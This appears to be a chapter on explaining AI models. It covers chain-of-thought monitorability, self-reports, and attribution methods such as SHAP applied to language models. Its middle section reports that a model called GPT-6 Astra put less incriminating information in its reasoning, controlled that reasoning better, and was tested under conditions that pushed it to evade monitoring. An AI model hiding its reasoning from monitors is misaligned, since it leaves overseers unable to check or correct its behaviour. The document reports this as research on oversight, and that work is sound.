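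Researchers disagree about how training affects a model's written reasoning. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* presents better monitorability as a by-product of rewarding models for correct answers. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites a study in which the same kind of training lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points. Both results could be right, because written reasoning can reveal misbehaviour and still leave out other influences on the answer.

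*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) studies how to train models whose reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. It notes that such reasoning is hard to mark right or wrong, because a planted hint caused an answer only if the model would have answered differently without it, and a single run can't show both outcomes.

Other researchers have trained models to report on their internal states. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) used interpretability methods to measure, for example, which parts of an input had affected an output, then trained models to state the results in words. Models generally described their own computations better than other models described them. Unlike the reasons in e-SNLI, these reports can be checked against measurements of the model, though the measurements are only as reliable as the methods that produced them.

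Anthropic tested self-reports from models without such training in October 2025. Its researchers added the direction for a concept to Claude's activations and asked whether the model detected anything unusual. Even with the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra said the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought and better able to control what appeared there. The model's system card, as quoted in The Stack, calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial" and reports it at most output lengths.

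OpenAI tested Astra both in ordinary conditions and in conditions that encouraged it to avoid detection. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes a system card passage reporting that monitorability decreased in the ordinary tests. But OpenAI based its warning that such models could evade monitoring largely on the other tests. It found no evidence of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text, and in a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. A chain of thought can therefore become less informative even as a model behaves better. OpenAI concluded that researchers need other ways to check models besides reading their reasoning. Attribution graphs, for example, can sometimes test whether a written step matches the internal computation.

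Some experts worry that future models will write down less of their reasoning. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which run activations through the same layers several times before producing a token. The experts mainly worry that other companies will take the technique further, until people can no longer read any of a model's reasoning steps.

### Using language models with the older methods

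Feature attribution is also harder to apply to language models. A loan-scoring model takes a dozen columns and produces one score, while a language model may take a prompt of thousands of words and produce several pages. The user first has to choose which part of the output to explain, such as the probability of one sentence. Because the prompt can be so long, software usually has to group its words into sentences or passages.

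Tests that delete one sentence at a time can also miss repeated information. If a contract states the same deadline twice, deleting either sentence may not change the model's answer, in which case both sentences score zero. Shapley values would divide the credit between them, but computing them requires many more runs of the model. Researchers can apply the same methods to a chain of thought. Lanham and colleagues cite a Shapley analysis by Gao, which found that some reasoning tokens affected the final answer much more than others.

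Language models can also turn an attribution chart into prose. Dwiyanti and colleagues built a package that sends SHAP scores and charts to ChatGPT, along with descriptions of the features and the intended reader. They tried it on a model that predicts liver disease from blood tests, age and sex. In early trials, ChatGPT sometimes confused the average prediction with the prediction for the patient, so they added definitions of both to the prompt.

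Seven people rated how well they understood the explanations, on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives the average ratings.

| Explanation | Five laypeople | Two doctors |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart alone | 1.55 | 3.25 |
| Chart with text from a simple prompt | 2.64 | 3.9 |
| Chart with text from the package | 3.28 | 4.2 |

The laypeople clearly preferred having text, while the doctors could already read the charts and wanted the text to be short. But the study measured only how well people felt they understood, not whether they could predict the model's output or notice a mistake. Seven people are also too few to show how most patients would respond.

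The text can also add reasons that the predictive model never used. For one patient, ChatGPT correctly reported that a high enzyme level had raised the predicted risk, then added that the level might be due to alcohol. That is medically plausible, and a patient could easily believe that the liver model had taken alcohol into account, but the model had no data on drinking.
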